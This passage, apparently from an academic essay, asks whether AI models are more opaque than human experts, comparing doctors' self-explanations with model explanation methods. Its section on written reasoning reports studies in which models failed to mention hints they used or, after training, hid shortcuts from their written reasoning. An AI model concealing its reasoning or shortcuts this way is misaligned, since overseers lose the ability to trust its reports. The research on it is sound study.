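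A strong suspicion was still informative. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most suspicious, an average of 11 showed cancer and two were normal. Among the 20 rated least suspicious, five showed cancer and four were normal, so a low rating did not rule out cancer. Gandomkar and colleagues add that the readers who do best with a half-second glimpse are not necessarily the best at ordinary reading.

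This makes the glimpse weaker support for the parity argument, which depends on expert judgments that are both opaque and good enough to trust. The glimpse is the most opaque judgment in these examples, but hospitals do not diagnose cancer from it, and Evans and colleagues say nobody should.

### What radiologists put in a report

An ordinary mammogram report contains much more than "I just know it's bad". The radiologist gives the location of a finding, describes its shape and edges, and grades the suspicion on a standard scale from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy".

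*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes the case of a 41-year-old woman. One radiologist had reported nothing. A second noticed a subtle "architectural distortion" in the centre of her right breast, where the normal pattern of the tissue looked pulled out of shape. It was visible in only one of the two standard views. This radiologist recommended further tests, and a biopsy confirmed cancer.

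A colleague who doubted this finding could look at the same place in the same view and decide whether the tissue was distorted. Nobody can check an overall impression from a half-second glimpse this way. The next doctor can also use the report to see where to aim the ultrasound and the biopsy needle.

Some of the judgment remains unexplained even here. Two trained people looked at the same image, and the word "distortion" doesn't explain why one of them noticed it. A beginner also can't learn from the word exactly how much irregularity is too much. The radiologist who says that a shadow's edge looks wrong, and attributes the rest to experience, has given a colleague something to check but not the full basis for the judgment.

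### Whether any of this is beyond words

Nobody has shown that any of these skills is impossible to put into words. The best candidate is what radiologists pick up in their first glimpse of an image, but the experiments recorded only ratings and clicks and didn't include long interviews about what the radiologists had noticed. Such interviews might reveal little, since the radiologists saw the image for only half a second. Without them, the results show that radiologists can't locate the abnormality but leave open whether they could describe what struck them.

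Researchers can also partly describe the impression by measuring the images. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, collected ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers who had done well in earlier tests of this kind. They then measured 130 features of each image's brightness and texture. Given one image from the quarter the readers found most suspicious and one from the quarter they found least suspicious, a program using these measurements could tell which was which about 79% of the time.

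Useful features included how widely the brightness varied and how lopsided its distribution was. Radiologists may not be responding to these features, and could hardly use them in conversation. Still, a cue that a computer can measure can be described, at least statistically.

People can also learn to recognise the cue without a description. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 untrained people nine practice sessions in which the only feedback was the correct category. Afterwards, 12 of them were better at recognising every type of abnormal case, including those with no visible lesion. Engineers train image models in much the same way. But a skill learned from examples may still follow a rule that can be stated. Chick sexers learned from examples too, and Biederman and Shiffrar still wrote a rule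 that worked for most of the pictures.

It would be very hard to prove that a skill can't be put into words, because a better interviewer or a new experiment might succeed where earlier ones failed. The evidence is much better for a weaker claim, that experts' explanations usually leave something out. The nurses' "look of the baby" and the chick sexers' rare types are examples. This claim is enough for premise 1 if opacity means that nobody can follow the full basis of a judgment.

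Premise 1 also holds in a practical sense. A doctor who gets a worried call from a nurse at three in the morning can't interview the nurse for two hours before deciding what to do. It makes little difference to the doctor whether the nurse's reasons are impossible to express or would only take a long time to draw out.

The difference matters more to the hospital, which can interview its nurses later and use what they say to train others. To judge whether a model is equally opaque, the hospital should therefore compare a nurse's first answer with the model's output alone, and the results of a skilled interview with what researchers can learn by studying the model with their best tools.

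## How well people explain their own judgments

A skilled interviewer can get a detailed explanation from an expert, but it may still be false. A radiologist who points to a shadow's irregular edge may have reacted to something else and settled on the edge afterwards because radiologists are supposed to look at edges. *Confabulation* means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons. Zerilli and colleagues and Buckner both rely on evidence that people often do this. The best-known experiments tested lay people on trivial choices, but psychologists have also compared doctors' explanations with their decisions.

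### Stockings and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's explanations of their own judgments. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected their choice when the interviewer asked.

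Nisbett and Wilson think people in this situation explain their judgments by looking for a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. The weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. If they are right, an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by asking people to read a woman's application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their accounts matched the real effects almost perfectly for her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), but the correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed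 how such details would affect their own ratings. Their guesses were about as accurate as the participants' accounts for both intelligence and liking.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that a fair test of whether people know what influenced their choice must ask about what really drove it. A commentary published with their review suggests that the shoppers compared the pairs from left to right and moved on whenever the next pair seemed just as good. This rule favours the last pair, but a shopper using it could truthfully deny choosing a pair for its position. The interviewer had also asked about a difference in quality that did not exist, so no shopper could have truthfully given the kind of answer the question invited.

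*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective and argues that their participants may have responded to what they thought the researchers wanted. Other critics reanalysed the job applicant study and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They also say their experiments do not prove that people could never be accurate.

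### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person why they had chosen it.

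People noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people were afraid to speak up.

When people were handed a photograph of a face they had not chosen, they explained their supposed choice with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the face they had been handed had, so these could not have been their original reasons. Others described the face they had chosen. One person, for example, praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different woman, who looked solemn.

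A fluent, confident explanation therefore doesn't prove that someone is reporting their real reasons. The experiment doesn't show how often people are wrong about their reasons for choices they did make, because the researchers had no independent record of those reasons. The choice also mattered little, and few people have had to learn to justify preferring one face to another. Doctors do learn to justify their decisions, and researchers can check their explanations against a long series of them.

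### How policy capturing works

The usual method is *policy capturing*, which *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) explains in detail. A researcher writes descriptions of many patients, varying pieces of information called cues, and a doctor judges each patient. A statistical technique called regression then finds the cue weights that best reproduce the doctor's judgments. The researcher also asks the doctor how much each cue mattered and compares the answer with the fitted weights.

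In an invented example, a doctor rates from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to eight patients.

| Patient | High cholesterol | Diabetes | Family history of heart disease | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 20 |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 24 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 42 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 58 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 62 |
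| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | 80 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84 |

Because every combination of cues appears exactly once, the weight of a cue is simply the average rating of patients who have it minus the average rating of those who don't. For high cholesterol, this is 71 − 31 = 40. The full formula is

rating = 20 + 40 × cholesterol + 20 × diabetes + 2 × family history,

where each cue counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. The formula comes within 4 points of every rating. Suppose the doctor then scores the importance of the cues as 10, 5 and 5 out of 10.

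| Cue | Fitted weight | Share of fitted weights | Doctor's score | Share of doctor's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 40 | 65% | 10 | 50% |
| Diabetes | 20 | 32% | 5 | 25% |
| Family history | 2 | 3% | 5 | 25% |

The doctor is right that cholesterol mattered twice as much as diabetes, but family history hardly mattered at all.

A mismatch does not always mean the doctor's account is wrong. If a cue raised the doctor's ratings of some patients and lowered those of others, the effects could cancel out and leave a statistical weight near zero, even though the doctor used the cue every time. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two models of the same person, one from statistics and one from the person's own description. Either could be inaccurate.

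### Family doctors and cholesterol drugs

In 1995, Evans, Harries and colleagues published a study of this kind, *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, with 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor rated 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 cues, for the same kind of drug. For each cue, the table shows how many doctors it significantly pushed towards prescribing, and how many said it had.

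| Cue | Cue had this effect (of 33 doctors) | Doctor said it did (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 31 | 34 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 28 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 7 | 27 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 6 | 28 |

Some of the gap may be statistical, since 130 cases can be too few to reveal a small influence. But the doctors typically rated the importance of family history at 7 out of 10, the same as diabetes. Its average weight was only 0.06 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.15 for diabetes.

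The doctors' mistakes were mostly claims to have used cues that had not affected their decisions. When they said they had ignored a cue, they usually had. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors were relevant but found it too hard to weigh so many at once. Their explanations matched what a doctor should consider more closely than what had changed their decisions.

The interviews did reveal reasons that the weights could not show. Eleven doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, even though smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some doctors saw no point in helping people who would not help themselves, while others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient stopped smoking. A patient could object to the first reason and accept the second, but either could produce the same negative weight.

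Later work suggests that doctors may make these mistakes because they confuse the information they looked at with the information that affected their decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) recorded which information 30 family doctors selected while deciding whether to prescribe. The importance the doctors gave each piece of information resembled how often they had looked at it, but not its effect on their decisions. A doctor may check a patient's family history, think about it, and honestly give it as a reason, although the decision would have been the same without it.

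Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found the same pattern. Harries also tested and rejected two explanations more favorable to the doctors. One was that they understood their decisions but could not put that understanding into words. The other was that the gap came from describing their thinking as a simple weighted sum.

### Other doctors

Rheumatologists, who treat diseases of the joints, have a similar problem. Kirwan and colleagues report a study of 89 rheumatologists in which models fitted to their judgments accounted for 73% of the variation. The weights that specialists say they give each cue account for only about 40%, and may do no better than equal weights. On new patients, the fitted models accounted for 88% of the variation and the doctors' own descriptions for 34%.

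These judgments were about patients described on paper, but that seems to matter little. When rheumatologists judged real patients and, some weeks later, written descriptions of the same patients, a typical correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.9.

Mistaken explanations can hide disagreements between colleagues. Two rheumatologists who shared patients thought they judged disease severity in much the same way, but one relied heavily on the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it.

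Talking about such differences may not help much. Two other clinicians each judged whether 90 patients described on paper were suitable for a trial, and their judgments correlated at 0.63. They then discussed their decisions in detail for an hour, and on new cases the correlation was 0.64. After they spent another hour looking at graphs of their fitted weights, it rose to 0.76. With only two people, some of the improvement could be chance or practice. Still, the first discussion, which barely changed their agreement, was the sort in which colleagues are supposed to learn each other's reasons.

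Some doctors explain their own judgments much better. Kirwan and colleagues describe two family doctors who diagnosed ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. The rules they stated fitted 87% and 84% of their judgments, while the best computed rules fitted 91% and 88%. Yet even small errors in a rule can mislead a colleague. Going by their stated rules, the two doctors would agree on 80% of cases, but going by the computed rules, they would agree on only 58%.

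Nisbett and Wilson were impressed that experts' explanations were as accurate as they were. In nearly all the research they looked at on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, the weight experts said they gave each factor at least partly matched the weight estimated from their actual judgments. These studies were almost the only evidence of accurate self-description they could find. They attributed the accuracy to training, since these experts learn explicit rules about what should count and can repeat them without observing their own thoughts. That may be true, but a doctor who asks a colleague for reasons wants to know what the decision was based on. If the colleague followed the rule and names it correctly, it makes no difference to the doctor whether the knowledge came from introspection or a textbook.

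### When people describe their thinking accurately

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can accurately report thoughts they are paying attention to at the time. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say, "twenty 36s are 720, four 36s are 144, so 864." The person pays attention to each step, and a listener can check that the steps lead to the answer.

On their account, people's reports are less reliable when they are asked later, because they have to remember or reconstruct what they thought, and when they are asked about causes that never entered their minds. The shoppers had both problems. Recognition is hard to report even at the time, since a person who recognises a face is aware of the result but not of any steps. By this standard, a chess master can explain a line of play well while calculating it, but a radiologist who judges a mammogram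 abnormal in half a second can say little about what made it look that way.

Asking people for their reasons can also change how they think. In 2011, Ericsson and two colleagues combined 94 studies and found that saying thoughts aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, but having to describe or explain those thoughts improved their performance. A hospital that wants to know how its radiologists normally read scans should therefore ask them to think aloud while reading rather than justify every step.

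Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, argue that the usual test, which asks people to state the weight they give each cue, underestimates what they know about their own judgments. They also asked students to pick out their own policy from a set of fitted ones. Many could, even though studies of stated weights usually suggest poor self-knowledge. This is evidence of insight, but picking out a policy is easier than describing one. A doctor who knew only that they were unusually reluctant to treat smokers might pick the right policy and still be wrong about everything else in it. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* asked 32 family doctors to pick out their own policies, and concludes that the results are consistent with doctors knowing how much they attend to each cue.

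In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students and added an interview. After one of the three switched choices, they left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how they had known they had decided, but never why they had preferred a face.

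| | With interview | Without interview |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the switch on seeing the photograph again | 32% | 10% |
| Noticed it then or identified it later | 80% | 33% |

The improvement is large, but many of the students identified the switched photograph only during questioning at the end, some of them after learning about the trick. The interviewer knew which photographs were false and might have unintentionally given hints. Petitmengin and colleagues recorded the interviews to check for such hints, but a recording of the words would not show a change of expression.

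The students also showed only that they remembered which face they had chosen, and someone can remember a face but be wrong about what made it attractive. To show that guided interviews produce more accurate reasons, researchers would have to interview doctors this way and compare their answers with the weights fitted to their judgments.

### How far to believe an expert's reasons

The studies of doctors suggest that they know fairly well what information they considered, but much less well how much it affected their decisions. If a family doctor says she prescribed a drug because of a patient's diabetes and family history, a colleague can reasonably infer that she considered both. It would be risky to infer that she would have decided differently without the family history.

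Some explanations are more reliable than others. When a radiologist refers a patient because a nodule has grown past the guideline's limit, the radiologist had to pay attention to the reason given. A note written at the time is more reliable still, because it does not depend on memory.

Explanations of a first impression are the hardest to assess. Policy capturing can test only cues that researchers have named and varied, such as cholesterol or diabetes. It can test a radiologist's claim that an edge "looks wrong" only if researchers can measure that quality or produce scans that differ in nothing else. None of the studies of doctors above did this, so they do not show whether radiologists are better or worse than family doctors at explaining their judgments.

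Hatherley and colleagues are therefore right that experts' explanations often fail to match how they made their judgments, at least when they explain how much each factor counted. But these explanations still have some value, and their faithfulness varies a great deal between tasks. The rheumatologists' descriptions accounted for 34% to 40% of the variation in their judgments, while the family doctors' rules for ear infections fitted more than 80% of their judgments.

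## How well models explain their own outputs

Premise 3, that some models are no more opaque than experts, does not require a model's explanations to be perfect, because doctors often misjudge how much each factor counted in their own decisions. A model's explanations can come from a second program that imitates it, from text the model writes, or from researchers who inspect its network. A hospital can ask a language model for its reasons, including the one that outperformed doctors on emergency cases, but it can't ask software that reads chest scans, which usually produces only a score.

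### A second program that imitates the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, a program that explains single outputs of almost any model. LIME doesn't read the model's parameters. It only needs to run the model many times. For an image, it works like this:

1. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
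3. It runs every copy through the model and records the score.
4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, in which each of a few patches adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

Copies that closely resemble the original count for more. LIME looks for the amounts that make the following quantity, added up over all the copies, as small as possible:

closeness to the original × (model's score − formula's score)²

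The patches with the largest amounts are the explanation. In an invented example, a model gives a cancer score of 0.90 to a scan showing a shadow and a metal clip from an earlier operation.

| Visible in the copy | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Shadow and clip | 0.90 |
| Clip only | 0.80 |
| Shadow only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

These scores fit the formula 0.20 + 0.10 × shadow + 0.60 × clip, where each feature counts as 1 if visible and 0 if not. The clip raised the score six times as much as the shadow did, so a radiologist would have good reason to dismiss the warning.

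LIME is close to policy capturing, the method psychologists use to find out what drives a doctor's decisions. But policy capturing describes a doctor's judgments across many patients, whereas LIME describes how a model behaves around one case. LIME can also use thousands of altered copies of that case, far more than a doctor would agree to rate.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations expose a bad model by deliberately training one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that had influenced the model's answer, three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Snow is easy to recognise once it is highlighted, and the students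 might have learned much less from a highlighted patch of breast tissue.

LIME can also reveal that a track record is misleading. One program that sorted online messages about Christianity from those about atheism was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the same subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time.

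LIME can measure how well its formula matches the model's scores on altered copies of an input, so Afroogh and colleagues go too far when they object that a second model used to explain the first is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown." Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough to read, and it found more than 90% of the features those models had used, but nobody can run that test on a model too complex to read.

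Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) raises the objection that a completely faithful explanation would make the model unnecessary. This objection has less force against LIME, because a formula can be accurate near one case without describing the rest of the model, just as a short stretch of a winding road can be almost straight.

In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the records. A second model built to imitate it could use race and predict its outputs fairly well, but would wrongly suggest that the original used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. Changing one fact at a time helps to avoid the mistake, because changing a defendant's recorded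 race would not affect the output of a model that ignores race.

Another problem with images is that a highlighted area shows where the model detected something but not what it detected. Rudin shows almost identical saliency maps of the same dog picture for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many recent language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers often test whether this text is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the text mentions the hint.

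*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on its own version of the test, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a third study, by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints therefore depends heavily on the hint and the task.

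The test resembles the stocking experiment, in which shoppers never named position as a reason for their choice, and it has a similar weakness. Researchers choose hints that have nothing to do with the right answer, so a model that fails to mention a hint might still accurately report which symptoms affected a diagnosis. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that as models improve, fewer hints sway them, which leaves the test with less to measure.

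Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. A model may answer yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions in answers to ordinary questions and found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

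Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts discussed in its written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Language models also justify choices that they had no particular reason to make. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers let random sampling pick one of a model's options and left the result in the conversation. The model's later preference matched the random pick in about 99% of runs, and its explanations supported that pick. When the researchers instead supplied a choice and a reason for it beforehand, the model gave that reason.

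*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) ran choice-blindness tests on both people and language models. Fifteen models each chose between two responses, and the researchers then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one. The task differed slightly from the one Johansson and colleagues gave people, because each model's original choice was still in the conversation, whereas a person holding a switched photograph has to rely on memory.

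Asking a model to explain its answer can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires the decision to be separate from the explaining, and cites evidence that asking for reasons can affect a model's accuracy. Ericsson's research found that people also performed differently when they had to explain their thoughts.

### How a model adds two numbers

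Researchers can sometimes compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. Every leading AI company now has a team that studies how its own models work internally, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. These teams look for patterns of activity in the network, trace how one pattern affects another, and change a pattern to see whether the output changes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applied this approach to simple addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Combining an estimate in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

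When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. This is the closest parallel to human confabulation, because there is independent evidence of how the model produced the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. The Plymouth family doctors made a similar mistake when they gave family history as a reason for prescribing.

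The school method still predicts Claude's answers to other easy sums, since it gives the same totals, but it could mislead anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 will be out by ten, while a model that combines an estimate with a last digit may fail in other ways.

Inspection of this kind provides a design explanation, which nobody can yet give for a radiologist's judgment. But Anthropic said that tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours and captured only part of the computation. A hospital could use such inspection to investigate a serious error, but not to explain every scan.

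Some newer tools translate a network's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that correctly identifying information in a network does not show how that information led to the answer. Doctors' reports of what they considered have the same limitation.

### Whether models can report their own internal states

The addition example leaves open whether models can sometimes report what happens inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by planting an internal state in a model and asking about it. For example, he recorded the network's activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a comparison text, which left a pattern for "all caps". He then added this pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the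 model whether it detected an injected thought.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and only when the pattern had the right strength and was inserted at the right layer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero for these models. In the all-caps example, the model reported the inserted pattern before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that models may have invented other details in their reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites research in which models detected something unusual but often named the wrong concept.

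When a model denies having information, the information may still be present, and the model may be able to report it if asked in a better way. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into a smaller model that normally denied the injection. Its internal activity contained clear signs of the concept, which faded in the last layers. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Similarly, the neonatal nurses could list many of the signs of infection only after careful interviews.

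These experiments test whether a model can detect an artificial disturbance, but a hospital would want to know whether it can explain a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing this, using much the same method that psychologists use on doctors. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each customer had five random preferences, such as a strong liking for low ceilings. The training data included the choices but did not state the preferences.

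The researchers used new choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each feature. In separate conversations, they asked each model to state its weights. The table shows the correlation between the stated and estimated weights, where 1 would be perfect.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the customers' preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
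| After practice at reporting weights for other customers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' guesses were almost useless, so common sense cannot explain the later results. Practice also helped the models describe preferences that the researchers had not given them. For GPT-4o, the correlation for these preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

Plunkett and colleagues say the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report giving to factors in a decision and the weights they actually give is about 0.80. This suggests that a trained model can describe how it weighs factors about as well as people can, but the human figure comes from a different study with different decisions. The researchers are also unsure whether the models were introspecting. Training them to make certain choices may also have taught them the matching descriptions.

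### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

Experts can sometimes learn from a model that cannot explain itself. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans. They kept those that were not typical of human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

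Four grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated these patterns. They next studied the moves AlphaZero had expected to come after it, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. Each player had 12 or 16 positions per stage, and the published percentages correspond to scores out of those totals.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
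| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one position, AlphaZero attacked a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The pawn move created a weakness that mattered several moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but understood the point after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

Together, the grandmasters found 13 correct moves out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. This is encouraging, but no comparison group solved the same positions without the lesson, and the second set may have been easier. A move counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's choice, and some players mentioned that move in their comments but then chose another.

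The grandmasters learned the ideas from examples, as chick sexers do, without anyone first putting the ideas into words. They could then describe some of what they had learned. Radiologists might learn a new warning sign from a scan model in the same way, though it would probably be harder because a scan model doesn't produce a sequence of moves for them to study.

### Predicting the next judgment

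The fairest way to compare experts with models is to test how well their explanations help other people predict their decisions. If a doctor says she prescribed a drug mainly because the patient had diabetes, that should help a colleague predict what she would do for a similar patient without diabetes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out a test of this kind for language models, in which an observer sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a related question.

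Mayne and colleagues applied a version of the test to 18 models. In one task, a model had to judge from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

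(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations were useful but left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. The average was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about who should die in a traffic accident.

Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

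Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored at least 30% for usefulness, but this was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements, so most of their value came from things an outsider could have worked out. Nisbett and Bellows found similarly that people's accounts of their own ratings were about as accurate as outsiders' guesses. The models' small advantage is still evidence that they have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

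These observers were AI models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such observers can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people, to see how closely AI observers' predictions matched theirs. Participants who read GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions were better at predicting its answers to follow-up questions when they also saw its explanations. The gain for AI observers was about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, so the result depends heavily on who is predicting.

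The form of an explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own written reasons with descriptions of how strongly each feature affected its answer. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the written reasons were much more helpful. Zerilli and colleagues regard a list of weighted factors as close to an ordinary reason, but such a list may be less useful for predicting the model's next answer.

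No published study seems to have tested doctors and models this way on the same cases. The 34% for the rheumatologists' own descriptions and the 11% to 37% for models measure different things. A direct comparison would be fairly easy. Researchers could give a model the 130 imaginary patients that the Plymouth doctors rated, ask both the model and the doctors for their reasons, and see whose next decisions a third party could predict better from those reasons.

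Until someone does this, premise 3 is plausible but unproven for language models that decide from a short list of facts. There is less evidence for models that read scans, because most of the prediction tests used questions or facts in words, and nobody has measured how well radiologists explain their first impressions.

### Asking again with one thing changed

Besides asking a model for its reasons, investigators can remove the metal clip from a copy of the scan, run the model again and see whether the score falls. This test is harder to run on a radiologist, who, like the human underwriter, would probably remember the original. A second radiologist might judge differently for unrelated reasons.

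Models can use this method on themselves. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models have difficulty ignoring a user's opinion once it is in the prompt. The researchers let a model send the question to a copy whose prompt left out the opinion. The copy's answer showed how the model would otherwise have answered, a check that isn't available to a doctor who has already read a colleague's diagnosis.

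A single rerun can mislead, because some language models give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for one model, even an observer who always knew its most likely answer could have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement. An investigator should therefore run both the original and the altered case several times before concluding that the alteration changed the answer.

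Reruns also depend on access. The maker of a scan model can alter a case and rerun the model thousands of times, but a hospital's software may accept each scan only once and return a score. In that case, the doctor on duty can question the radiologist more easily than the model.

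## Whether experts are really trusted on their track records

Patients who accept a radiologist's reading have almost never seen that radiologist's sensitivity and specificity, and the hospital may not know them either. Patients know that the radiologist trained for years, holds a licence and has the respect of colleagues. This is a problem for premise 2, that people have good reason to trust opaque experts on their track record. If trust rests on degrees and reputation, defenders of the parity argument can't simply claim that a model with an equally good record deserves the trust that experts already get for theirs.

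Research on expertise also relies heavily on reputation. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) says that researchers in Klein's field, who study firefighters and other skilled professionals, most often identify experts by asking their peers. A fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would have spread less with that captain in charge. The paper gives chess ratings as a rare case in which a standard measure exists.

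### Chess ratings

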